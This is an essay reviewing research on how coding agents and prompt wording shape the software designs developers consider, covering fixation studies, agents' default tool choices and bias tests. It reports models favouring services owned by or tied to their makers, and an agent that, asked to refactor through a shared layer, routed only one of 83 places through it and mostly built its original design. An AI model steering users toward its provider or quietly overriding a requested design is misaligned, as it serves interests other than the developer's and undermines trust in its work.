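The researchers labeled 76 model-related actions by seven participants as fixation. Participants later reversed 33 of these (43.4%), compared with 29.5% of all model-related actions. No other common category had a higher rate. The difference is significant when tested alone (p = 0.007), but would not be after a strict correction for the 13 observed categories. The test also treats every action as independent, although one participant can produce several fixated actions in a row.

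In the paper's example, a participant copied code for reading a file from ChatGPT into an online notebook, where programmers run code in separate cells. When the code produced an error, she blamed the notebook and kept duplicating the same cell until she noticed that the path to the file was wrong.

She was fixated on an explanation for an error and was not choosing between designs. Zhou and colleagues define fixation as holding on to initial assumptions despite new information, contradictory evidence or a change in scope. Their category includes anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of the effort already put into it. It is therefore much broader than design fixation, and the 43.4% includes repeated failed fixes as well as any designs that participants never questioned.

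Reversals also reveal fixation only when it causes a problem quickly. The developer in the export example would probably not reverse the background job, because it works. An observer would have little reason to label it as fixation either, because a developer who never thinks of a nightly schedule won't do or say anything about it. Zhou and colleagues saw no cases of "resort to default", their category for accepting a default without seeking alternatives. Participants may never have done this, but it is also hard to see in a recording.

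Some participants had the opposite problem and trusted their own work or judgement too much. The researchers labelled 31 model-related actions by five participants as self-preference, and participants reversed 12 of them (38.7%). One developer asked ChatGPT for help with a fault, dismissed its answer and carried on with his own incorrect assumptions. After an early wrong answer, he also rejected a later correct one because it seemed to be "providing the same thing again".

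Self-preference and fixation were more common among the seven participants who mostly kept the demanding thinking for themselves and gave the model repetitive work. One of them disliked HTML and struggled to build a dashboard without it. The seven who handed over demanding work were more often too optimistic about the model and sometimes lost track of its long answers. With seven people in each group, these differences could reflect personality or the project, but they fit the finding that design students without an example stayed close to their own first idea.

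### The same biases before language models

The earlier field study *Cognitive Biases in Software Development* (a version of a paper first published in 2020) provides a rough comparison. Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues observed ten developers at an American start-up, who were not using language models, during an ordinary working day. The 2026 study, which Chattopadhyay also worked on, took its definition of a reversed action and its older set of categories from the earlier one.

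| Actions | Number | Labelled as biased | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, no language model | 2,084 | 45.7% | 53.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, all actions, same ten categories | 2,013 | 47.1% | 25.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues, model-related, 15 categories | 808 | 56.4% | 29.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, other actions, 15 categories | 1,205 | 43.7% | 22.2% |

The overall rate of biased actions was nearly the same in both studies. Developers were evidently prone to biased decisions before they had language models, so a high rate today does not by itself show that AI has made their judgement worse.

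The earlier study also includes a clear case of a developer who explored too little without any AI. He needed some of the data in a large table but did not know how to write the query, so he decided that the "easiest thing to do" was to collect the data by hand in his own code. After 18 minutes he realised this was much harder than he had expected, and he went back to learn how to write the query. His own sense of what would be easy had delayed the alternative, as a model's proposal might have.

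Using the same categories, developers reversed 80% of biased actions in the earlier study and 27% in the later one. Models may have helped people avoid some dead ends, or people may have kept poor code because it ran, but the studies also had different participants, projects and researchers doing the labelling. With the older categories, the later study found no significant link between bias and reversal. Even with the new ones, participants reversed biased model-related actions (29.8%) about as often as model-related actions in general (29.5%). A bias label is therefore a poor guide to whether a decision turned out badly, at least within an hour.

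### How a chat model affects the search for ideas

*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026) came closer to measuring what programmers consider. Twenty students each wrote four short Python programs. They could use Copilot's chat, which ran GPT-4.1, for two of the programs and had no outside help, not even a web search, for the other two. In each condition, one task was algorithmic, with limits on running time or memory, and the other was a small system design task, such as a calendar that handles scheduling conflicts.

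Participants generated ideas less often, and spent less time doing so, when they had the chat. Without it, seven of them looked at several algorithms before choosing one. Three of those seven pasted the entire problem into the chat when they had it. One of the three said that the model "made me lazy" and reported dropping a creative idea because it seemed like too much effort.

The chat's effect on the finished programs depended on the task. Among solutions that were at least partly correct, algorithmic programs were much more alike with the chat, with an average distance between them 44.9% smaller. Only two of the four algorithmic problems had enough solutions in both conditions to compare directly, but programs for both were more alike with the chat. System design programs were 15% further apart with the chat, though this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). The algorithmic tasks produced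 nine distinct ideas without the chat and six with it, while the design tasks produced 11 without it and 13 with it, but neither difference was significant.

The system design result is the most relevant here, and it does not support the idea that AI suggestions narrow the range of designs. Participants thought less for themselves, but their designs remained about as varied as before. Different prompts may have led the model to different designs, or the tasks may have been so open-ended that even similar advice produced different programs. But the tasks fit in a single file and took about 15 minutes, so they hardly resemble design decisions that a team has to work with for years. The measure also compares designs across participants, so it can't show whether any one participant considered more than one design.

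The chat also improved correctness. The researchers rated 32 of the 40 programs written with it fully correct, compared with 18 of the 40 written without it.

How participants used the chat may matter more than whether they had it. Eight of them worked out their own ideas and had the model write the code, and together they had 49 moments of sudden insight. Another eight, who let the model lead on ideas or relied on it throughout, had 11 in total. But participants chose how to work, so those who already had a good idea may have been more likely to ask the model to build it.

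The experiment provides little evidence about unrequested proposals because the researchers turned off Copilot's automatic completions. In trial runs, these had often shown a nearly finished solution before participants had started to think, and some complained that this limited them. In the main experiment, participants could decide when to ask, much like the pilots in the on-request group.

### What studies of current agents measure

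As of December 2026, no experiment with current coding agents appears to have counted the designs that developers weigh before committing to one, though recent studies cover related questions. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) gave eight of 16 developers a graph alongside the chat and examined their understanding of the project, performance, mental effort and trust. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) examines how varied the results are when people describe software in plain language and let a system build it. It covers a single group of builders and cannot separate the influence of the model from that of the platform, the instruction people received or the builders' own habits. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) organises the work around individual design decisions, but a developer can notice a decision without weighing a second option.

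Some indirect evidence comes from *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), which studied how developers review an agent's plan. In initial interviews with ten practitioners, six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood the request rather than whether its proposal would work.

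The researchers then built Waypoint, a tool that displays an agent's plan as a structured document. The tool prompts the agent to state its assumptions and, for important decisions, its reasons and the alternatives it rejected. Sixteen developers each planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of a current agent, either Claude Code or Codex. They made 83 separate requests or comments with Waypoint and 54 with plan mode. Reviewing and revising the plans took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with plan mode.

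Participants made more requests for tests or other evidence with Waypoint than with plan mode (20 versus 6), and more corrections or additions to the required behaviour (15 versus 7). The number of requests that constrained how the agent should build the feature was about the same (6 versus 7). In this small sample, showing the rejected alternatives did not lead participants to redirect the design more often. They may still have read the alternatives and agreed with the agent, which a count of requests would not show.

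Participants felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions with Waypoint, and 15 of the 16 said it helped them better understand what the agent would do, but their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly. Agents later carried out all 32 plans and built 16 more implementations without a plan. Every implementation passed the tests of the required behaviour, so the tests did not distinguish well-considered designs from those nobody had questioned.

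One participant using the ordinary plan mode did ask for a refactoring, because the agent's approach would have meant changing 83 places in the code one by one. The revised plan introduced a shared layer for data access. The agent created this layer but routed only one of the 83 places through it. It added separate filters to the others, across 34 files, so it mostly built the design it had first proposed.

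## What coding agents choose when the developer does not specify

Whether agents narrow the range of designs developers see depends partly on how much the agents' proposals vary. The most detailed measurements cover individual technologies rather than whole designs. They come from Amplifying, a company that studies which developer tools coding agents choose and sells its help to the makers of those tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents' choices matter.

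### 2,430 requests to Claude Code

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, open-ended requests that named no product, such as "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use". The requests covered 20 categories of technology, including databases, payments and background jobs, with five wordings for each.

The agent worked in four small starter projects: a project-management site built with the Next.js framework, a data service in Python, an invoicing app that runs in the browser and a command-line tool. Some categories didn't suit some projects, which left 270 combinations of request and project. Three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) answered each one three times in the same version of Claude Code, giving 2,430 responses. The researchers reset the files after every request so that one choice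 could not influence the next.

A separate Claude Code agent then read each response and recorded its main choice. It identified a choice in 2,073 responses (85.3%). In 136 of the others, the agent being studied had asked a clarifying question instead. This was fairly common for background jobs, where it might ask how many jobs to expect and whether they had to survive a restart. The percentages for each choice leave these responses out, so they slightly overstate how decisive the agent was.

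Amplifying later repeated the requests with newer models, including Fable 5, in *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026). The table shows the most common choice in some of the categories where choices were most and least concentrated.

| Category | Three models, February 2026 | Fable 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
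| Ready-made interface components | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
| Caching (keeping results for reuse) | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |
| File storage | AWS S3, 33% | AWS S3, 30% |
| Background jobs | BullMQ, 26% | ARQ, 29% |
| Real-time updates | Custom code, 21% | Server-sent events, 40% |

The lower percentages partly come from combining different projects. Fable 5 chose shadcn/ui 52% of the time overall because it always chose it in the Next.js project and always chose a rival, Mantine, in the browser app. A developer working on only one of these projects would have seen no variety.

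In the February study, coding agents made the same choice in all three runs of a request 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from 93% for automated testing and release to 40% for real-time updates, and was 47% for background jobs.

Responses also offered few alternatives, recommending an average of 0.7 to 1.0 other tools as a second choice, depending on the model. The models sometimes mentioned tools without recommending them. Redux, a well-known library for managing an application's data, came up in passing 23 times and as a second choice twice, but was never the main choice. A developer who asks for other options may therefore get them.

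### Products are not designs

These figures are counts of products, which don't correspond exactly to designs. BullMQ and Inngest both run background jobs, so an agent that switches between them is offering the developer with the failing export the same design twice. The label "custom code" covers solutions that may have little in common. Many of the requests, such as those for background jobs, also specify part of the design already.

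The study comes closest to measuring design when it records whether the agent wrote a feature itself or adopted an existing product. This affects where the data is kept and who maintains the code. Custom code accounted for 12% of main choices in February. It appeared in 12 categories and led in three: real-time updates, authentication and feature flags, which are switches for turning a feature on or off. (A later article by Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, gives 12 as the number of categories where it was the top choice, which the study's own tables contradict.)

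Newer models choose custom code more often. In Amplifying's later count, it made up 11% to 14% of the three earlier models' choices, 20.5% of Opus 4.8's and 21.4% of Fable 5's. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did so in 57% of its caching choices.

Fable 5 named a product that could later replace its custom solution in about a third of cases (53 of 163), and it named Redis for all 16 of its custom caches. The developer learns of a second option this way, but only after the agent has built the first.

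### Differences between agents

Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave the same requests to Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3. The two agents had the same most common choice in seven of 12 categories. In six of those seven, that choice was custom code, so the agents may have built quite different things.

Two of the gaps involved products that the agents' makers had bought. Codex chose Statsig, which OpenAI had acquired, in 27% of responses about feature flags, and Claude Code never chose it. Claude Code chose Bun, which Anthropic had acquired, in 63% of responses about JavaScript runtimes (the programs that execute JavaScript code), compared with 13% for Codex. Ong cautions that documentation or training data could produce the same gaps without deliberate steering.

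*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test that gives more reason to suspect a link. It used 20 programming tasks for which several companies offer comparable services, and compared ten models whose makers own or have close ties to one of these companies with three models that have no such ties. When the models wrote code in a single response, six of the ten chose the affiliated company's services significantly more often than the unaffiliated models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When they worked as agents, the largest gap was 39.2 points. The comparison controls for a service's general popularity, which should affect all the models, but it does not identify the cause of the gap.

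Switching to another company's agent may add less variety than one would expect. *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5 with two Chinese models, each running in its maker's own agent. On English requests, any two models made the same main choice 59% to 63% of the time. In a rerun of English and Chinese requests, each model repeated its earlier choice 65% to 79% of the time. Asking a different model therefore changed the answer only somewhat more often than asking the same model again.

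More recent agents can still differ a lot. In Amplifying's tests, OpenAI's Dots mostly built apps on OpenAI's own platform, while Meta's Muse used four combinations of technologies.

### Where a default choice comes from

Suppose a developer types "add caching" in a small Python project. The model has learned from existing code which tools tend to appear in similar projects, and later training has made some kinds of answer more likely than others. Along with the request, the model receives the harness's standing instructions, a list of tools the agent can call, and any instruction files in the project. The agent then reads the project's code. Each of these can affect how the agent adds caching, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

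Ong considers training data the biggest influence on what agents choose. One argument is that rewording a request left the choice unchanged about 76% of the time. This suggests that exact wording often matters little, but the project also stayed the same, which could explain the stability equally well.

Ong also notes that newer models choose newer tools. When choosing a database library in the Next.js project, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 always picked the more recent Drizzle. Ong attributes this to more recent training data, but Amplifying's July report gives both models the same training cutoff, August 2025, so that is not an obvious explanation. The mix of data may have differed, or later training could have caused the change.

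Popularity can't fully explain these choices either. Redux has a large share of its market, yet Claude Code never chose it. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found a similar mismatch in cloud hosting. More than 30% of the code samples from seven models used Amazon's services and only 2% used Microsoft Azure, proportions that did not reflect the companies' market shares. Market share is only a rough guide to how often a product appears in training data, but the mismatch suggests that other factors matter, such as how AI companies select the data and train their models.

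Later training may also reduce variety, because developers often reward coding models for programs that pass tests. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, cite evidence that models often repeat the same implementations when correctness is the only goal. This is plausible because a second working design gets no more reward than the first. Amplifying did not test whether this explains Claude Code's choices.

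The effect of existing code is easier to observe. Fable 5's most common choice differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined changes that agents proposed to software projects and found that the agents' choice of libraries followed what is usual for each programming language. The libraries they added were mostly for testing and development, so agents seem fairly cautious about adding libraries that the finished product depends on.

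Ong quotes a standing instruction to Claude Code to "use existing libraries and utilities, and follow existing patterns". In the export example, the queue for welcome emails is such a pattern, and following it leads to a background job. An empty project has no pattern to follow, so the instruction rules out almost nothing. Ong infers that the model's training then determines the choice. This is plausible, although the request and the available tools still influence it.

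Once the agent has written the first file of an empty project, the same instruction also favours whatever the agent chose by default. Catal and colleagues had agents build projects of ten files, four of which had no technical reason to use the same provider as the first. In the strongest case, when a model had chosen its affiliated provider in the first file, that provider accounted for 90.3% of the choices in those four. Some of this may be a standing preference that the model would have shown in each file anyway.

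Developers can override a default in a project instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, with a line like "Use Zustand for state" (Zustand is an alternative to Redux). Ong reports one engineer's impression that a well-written file cut suggestions of the "wrong architecture" by about 70%. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned controlled experiment on whether such files change agents' choices, but there are no results yet.

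The available tools probably also affect what an agent chooses, because it can easily use software that is already installed but may be unable to open an account with an outside service. In one response, Fable 5 wrote its own login system, with the explanation that Supabase, a hosted service, "needs an account and API keys only you can create". That may be the real reason, but a model's explanation doesn't prove what caused its choice, and Ong has not tested the effect of installed tools separately.

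### How alike repeated answers are

Research on earlier models found similar concentration. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 525 Python tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 libraries. The study also described five projects for which the researchers considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to respond very quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

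Twist and colleagues asked the same models which language would be best for each project. The top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only seven of the 40 combinations of model and project. Current models may be more consistent, but if the gap persists, a developer who asks for advice before any code exists could hear about options the agent would not have built.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which studied open-ended writing rather than code, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to the same requests and searched for groups of 50 very similar responses. If each model had its own style, all 50 responses in a group would come from a single model. On average, each group contained responses from about eight models.

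Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original paper overstated the problem because it compared responses to the same request with responses to unrelated ones. Answers to the same question will resemble each other more than answers to different questions. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but they found that prompting reliably made responses more varied. They leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

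The clearest comparison for code is between models and people solving the same problems. Jangra and Muresan asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming-contest problems. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different solutions would give the same variety. The score is exp(−Σ *λ* log *λ*), where the *λ* values are the eigenvalues of a matrix of pairwise similarities between solutions, scaled to add up to 1. For example, a set with 25 copies each of two completely different solutions has a score of 2.

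The human solutions scored 14.27 for variety, about three times the most varied model's score of 4.84, even though each model supplied roughly twice as many solutions as the people did. Asking models for variety raised their scores to as much as 70.5% of the human score. Combining ordinary answers from all 24 models helped less than using one model with a suitable prompt, because the models tended to choose the same popular approach.

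*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that different prompting strategies hardly changed the structure of the code, while combining models made it more varied. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the two may be compatible, since rewording a task is different from asking for a solution unlike the previous ones. The studies also measured different things, and code can differ in structure while using the same algorithm.

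### Why a default may be the right choice

Agents may keep making the same choice because it is a good one. Few teams would benefit from a new way of taking card payments, so Stripe's 100% share is little cause for concern. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot tell whether an agent recommends a tool because it is better or because it appeared more often in training. Twist and colleagues note that well-established libraries often lead to more reliable code, work well with other software and let people build a first version faster.

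An agent may also write better code with tools it has seen often. Ong quotes Boris Cherny, the founding engineer of Claude Code, as saying that his team chose technologies "the model was already fluent in". *Declarative by Design, Assistable Only by Convention* (2026) proposes a way to test the hypothesis that assistants handle some frameworks for building AI agents much better than others, partly because of the frameworks' documentation. If the hypothesis is right, a tool that would be slightly better for an expert could be worse for a developer who relies on an agent to maintain the code.

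This defence doesn't justify adding a popular library to a program that doesn't need it. The older models in Twist and colleagues' study used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The researchers' complaint that models overlook newer libraries is weaker, because they judged those libraries by how fast they were gaining GitHub stars, which doesn't show that the libraries suited the tasks.

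The defence also applies to less of what newer agents do, because they write more custom code, which has no public documentation or other users. Custom code can still be sensible. Fable 5 wrote that a cache in the program's own memory suits a service that runs as a single process, and that Redis could replace it if the service grew. Amplifying considers such shortcuts fine for a cache but advises a second look when an agent writes its own login system.

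Even a very narrow set of defaults would not show that developers consider more options without an agent. Jangra and Muresan compared each model with many people, but one person working alone may think of only one solution. Amplifying did not give its requests to developers, and someone who has used Redux for years might have chosen it again without considering alternatives.

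## How the wording of a request changes the designs produced

An agent's defaults matter most where a request leaves a choice open, so developers can influence its designs through what they ask for and how they phrase it. Phrasing also affects human designers, and the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which people designed the same app from the same list of wishes, labelled in different ways.

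### The same wishes as "requirements" or "ideas"

Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014), in *Requirements fixation*, gave 42 people a list of wishes for a health and fitness app. They called the wishes "requirements" for one randomly chosen group and "ideas" for the other. The requirements group produced designs that were significantly less original (Mann-Whitney U = 116.5, p = 0.004).

Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, then had judges score the same designs for practicality and ran a second experiment with 34 postgraduate students in Finland. Both experiments used the same 25 wishes. One idea read "The system might measure calorie intake", and the requirements version changed "might" to "shall". In the second experiment, the requirements were also sorted into five levels of priority. Participants had an hour to sketch the app on paper templates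 of blank phone screens.

Two judges scored each design from 1 to 5 for originality (how new and unlike existing apps it was) and practicality (how straightforward and suited to real use it was). They graded three designs together to agree on a standard, then worked separately, and a third expert settled disagreements. In the first experiment, the judges agreed on the originality of 34 of the 42 designs and the practicality of 36. One judge, Mohanani, knew the hypothesis, though the designs were shuffled and carried no names.

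| Experiment | Label on the wishes | Mean originality | Mean practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 42 people | Ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| First, 42 people | Requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Second, 34 people | Ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Second, 34 people | Prioritised requirements | 2.06 | 3.12 |

All four differences between the labels were statistically significant. In the first experiment, 12 of the 21 designs based on ideas scored 4 or 5 for originality, compared with one of the 21 based on requirements. But in the second experiment, 11 of the 17 designs based on ideas scored only 1 or 2 for practicality, compared with six of the 17 based on prioritised requirements.

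A client who writes "shall" seems surer of what they want than one who writes "might", so it is sensible for a designer to follow that list more closely. Participants rated the list as more important when it contained requirements. The word "requirement" causes trouble when it implies more certainty than anyone has, and Mohanani and colleagues suggest keeping it for wishes that are important and backed by ample evidence.

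Neither score counts the options a designer considered.

### How 21 pairs treated a doubtful list

*How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues, 2021) examines why requirements make designs less original. The researchers recorded 21 pairs of designers, nine of professionals and 12 of students, as they talked through the same task for up to an hour. All the pairs received the prioritised "shall" list, which contained many ill-considered, inconsistent or overcomplicated items meant to make them sceptical.

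The researchers counted an instance of fixation whenever a pair accepted part of the task or an early idea, or rejected a new idea, without discussion. They counted an instance of critical thinking when a pair questioned something before accepting it. They found 1,006 instances of fixation and 298 of critical thinking. Only two pairs expressed doubts about the requirements, and only one wanted to ask the client about unclear ones.

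Two thirds of the critical thinking was discussion of the design, mostly about how to lay out the app. The researchers recorded 48 attempts to come up with more than one design option, all by 14 of the 21 pairs. This is fairly close to a count of options considered, although many concerned details such as which screen a feature belonged on.

More experienced developers tended to show more fixation (r = 0.53, p = 0.014), although the researchers had not planned this test.

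The researchers conclude that formal requirements reduce creativity by causing fixation and hindering critical thinking. The study can't establish this, because no pairs worked from a list of ideas for comparison. More than half of the instances of fixation (517) involved pairs favouring their own early ideas, which they might have done with any list. Quick agreement is also normal in conversation and sometimes justified. Still, designers in the recordings rarely challenged a written list, even a bad one. A developer whose task description reads "the system shall email a download link" may likewise spend an hour on the email without asking whether customers need one.

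### How PROBE-SWE tests models

Language models learn from human writing, so they may react to wording much as people do. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROBE-SWE, which tests whether biased wording in a question about software changes a model's answer. It covers eight biases, including anchoring and framing.

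Each test has two versions of a dilemma. The researchers first write a neutral version in which a developer asks which of two options to choose. They translate it into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and add rules for accepted software practices so that Prolog can derive the better option. If models do not usually choose that option in the neutral version, the researchers revise it. They then create the second version by adding a few words that favour the worse option. Prolog must still reach the same answer in the same number of steps, to check that the added words have not changed the logic.

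One dilemma is based on a developer in the earlier field study who collected data by hand instead of writing a query. The biased version emphasises that the manual approach is quick, which is untrue in practice, and the neutral version omits this claim. In a dilemma about framing, the biased version might include the question "isn't it more exciting to release now and worry later?"

The researchers wrote 16 pairs by hand, had models generate the rest, and used automatic checks to discard faulty ones. Three experts reviewed a sample of 120 and judged 98.5% of the dilemmas correct.

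A model's sensitivity to a bias is how much its answers differ between the two versions. Average sensitivity ranged from 5.9% for anchoring to 35.3% for hindsight bias (judging a past decision by how it turned out). The effect of framing was 23 percentage points larger on complex dilemmas than on simple ones.

These rates depend heavily on which model generated the dilemmas. For anchoring, every model tested changed more than 11% of its answers on dilemmas generated by a DeepSeek model, but almost none on those generated by two OpenAI models. Framing rates ranged from 39% on the DeepSeek dilemmas to 5% on those from GPT-4o Mini. The low average for anchoring may therefore reflect the dilemmas as much as the models tested.

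A changed answer is not always a mistake. If a developer says that collecting the data by hand is quick, the statement is some evidence that it is. The Prolog check guarantees only that the claim makes no difference under the rules the researchers chose.

More importantly, both versions of every dilemma in PROBE-SWE name both options, so it can't show whether wording keeps anyone from thinking of an option. The anchoring experiments with developers have the same limitation.

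### Which instructions made models more consistent

Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026), in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, tested whether extra instructions could reduce the effect. They used 2,368 pairs and six inexpensive models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families, and ran each version five times. The table gives the overall share of answers that changed.

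| Instruction added to the prompt | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
| Explain why the decision might be biased | 13.3% |
| Do not let any cognitive bias influence the reasoning | 10.3% |
| "You are an unbiased software engineer" | 10.2% |
| Both of the previous two | 8.3% |
| Describe the relevant best practices, then use them to justify the decision | 7.2% |
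| Describe and use best practices, and avoid cognitive bias | 6.3% |

Step-by-step reasoning, which is often recommended for difficult questions, made the models less consistent. Without any added instruction, DeepSeek R1 Distill, which was trained to reason this way, was the most sensitive to wording. The researchers suggest that loaded wording skews the reasoning, so more reasoning can amplify the bias.

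Asking the model for best practices first roughly halved the rate. For example, a model might write that maintainability matters more than speed in a system that has to last for years, then apply this to the two options. It can then base the decision on something other than the developer's phrasing. The exception was hindsight bias, which could get worse, perhaps because models chose practices that explained the outcome they had been given. The reduction for anchoring was not statistically significant.

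The researchers also tried a more realistic question, "What do you suggest?", on 40 dilemmas with two of the models. The rate of changed recommendations fell from 40% to 27.5% with GPT-4o Mini and from 40% to 30% with Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence is weak because both differences could be due to chance and the researchers had picked dilemmas where the instruction had already worked.

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Sovrano and colleagues did not test the most capable models because of the cost, but larger models may be susceptible too. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, three of them proprietary, on whether pieces of code were secure. It found that framing and anchoring shifted all eight models' judgments of identical code.

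### Few loaded phrases in real prompts

Biased wording matters less if developers seldom use it. Sovrano and colleagues searched for such wording in DevGPT, a collection of 35,784 prompts that developers had sent to ChatGPT. A classifier flagged prompts that might contain a biasing phrase, and a language model narrowed these to 5,269 about coding and then to 239 likely cases. One of the researchers checked the 239 by hand and confirmed 97, or 1.84% of the 5,269. Framing appeared in 0.47% and anchoring in 0.11%.

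The counts are lower bounds, because the researchers counted only explicit phrases and did not check the prompts that the classifier had not flagged. The researchers also call the percentages lower bounds, but these are shares of the 5,269 flagged prompts, and the share among all coding prompts could be lower. A safer lower bound is 97 of all 35,784 prompts, or 0.27%.

Some of the confirmed phrases seem harmless. "Add more exciting css too" counted as framing, and "The previous version was fine" counted as anchoring, although it may well have been true.

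The search also excluded routine implementation instructions unless they plausibly worked as a bias, so its results are of little use for estimating how often developers name a design in their requests. Naming a design could affect the designs they see much more than an adjective does.

### Naming a background job or stating the need

For the failing export, a developer could write:

> Add a background job that builds the annual report and emails the customer a link.

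Or they could write:

> Our largest customers can't download their annual report. It takes several minutes to build, and the browser times out. They need complete figures, and nobody else may see them. We don't know yet whether yesterday's figures would be recent enough. Suggest a few different solutions before you write any code.

The first request is neutrally worded, but it rules out the other three designs. This is efficient if the developer has already compared them. If the background job was just the first idea that came to mind, the designs never get compared, because the agent has good reason to treat the instruction as a decision. The second request leaves all four designs open and includes the uncertainty about yesterday's figures, which could determine which one to choose.

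The wording of a request can limit the answer even when a developer doesn't mean to propose a solution. The coding guide *Answer Injection* describes a developer who wanted two running copies of Claude Code to exchange messages and asked whether Claude Code could communicate with another Claude Code. The model looked for a built-in messaging feature and correctly answered that there was none. When the developer later asked how to send a message from one terminal window to another, the model suggested two tools. The first question had limited the search to one product's features, and the developer noticed this only after discovering by accident that such messages were possible.

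In *What Not to Do* (2026), the development company Software Mansion similarly advises developers to describe the problem and its constraints, ask for several approaches, and mention their own idea late, if at all. They can then compare their idea with the alternatives instead of asking the agent to confirm it. This advice comes from experience rather than experiments, but it fits the finding that people explore more kinds of solution when they see an example later rather than earlier.

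Leaving the background job out of the request may not be enough, since the agent will still find the queue for welcome emails in the code. Asking for several solutions probably matters more. When Jangra and Muresan prompted three models for varied solutions to contest problems, they got the equivalent of about six completely different ones. But asking for variety doesn't guarantee that the extra designs are good.

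### What a detailed request secures and removes

Good evidence also supports precise requests. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people wrote a short Python program with GPT-4o. The program either suggested meeting times or checked whether there were enough resources for a set of requests. One group could start prompting at once. A second had to write down the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third filled in a longer template that also asked what must always be true, what the program must never do, how it should handle unusual cases and how it should choose between equally valid results.

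The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Compared with the first group, the second had 8.7% fewer failures and the third had 47.2% fewer. The third group also judged its work more realistically, while participants without these explicit rules overestimated their code's correctness by about 23 percentage points. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may infer unstated rules better, but no model has access to a customer's rules if nobody has written them down.

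Participants given the longer template were asked how the program should behave, not which design to use. A developer can answer this precisely and still leave the structure open. For example, they could specify that no customer may ever see another's sales, that a failed export must not produce a partial file, and that, if the design uses email, a repeated request must not send two emails. These rules would apply to any of the four designs.

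Other kinds of detail do restrict the design. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) found in *More Than a Score* that stating inputs and outputs explicitly, covering unusual cases and breaking the task into steps improved generated code the most. The steps tell the model how to solve the problem, so they can make the code more correct while excluding other approaches. More detail does not always make code more correct, however. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines cases in which models wrote correct code from a vague description after failing with a fuller one.

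Even a request that describes only behaviour can leave a single design. Suppose the developer adds three rules to the request for the export:

| Rule | Design it rules out |
|---|---|
| Customers must receive one complete file. | Letting customers query the data |
| Customers must be able to close the browser tab. | Building the report while the customer waits |
| The file must include today's sales. | Preparing reports overnight |

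Only the background job meets all three. If customers really need all of this, the request has led to the right design and ruled out a version that leaves out today's sales. But the developer may have written the last rule only because the existing export happens to include today's sales. In that case, the rule has excluded nightly reports without anyone considering them. The agent can't tell this rule from a real need, and tests based on the request will confirm that the file includes today's sales. Since the result matches the request, the developer has no reason to reconsider nightly reports.

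One remedy is to state how certain each rule is. In *Requirements Fixation*, a preprint of the study of 21 pairs, Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues suggest calling an untested wish an "unvalidated idea" instead of an optional requirement. In the export request, the developer could write that the file *might* need to include today's sales and that nobody has asked the customers. This gives the agent a reason to suggest nightly reports or ask about the rule. None of these studies tested whether agents propose more designs when a request says "might", and the human designers who worked from ideas produced less practical work. If customers have already said they need today's sales, the developer should write "must", because softer wording would invite designs that don't work for them.

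## Which decisions developers keep when they delegate

If a request leaves the design open, whoever acts first chooses it, and that is often the agent. Developers can take back the decision by writing the plan themselves, questioning the agent's draft or rejecting the result. The evidence on how often they do this comes from one controlled comparison, a few dozen recorded sessions, and several surveys and interviews.

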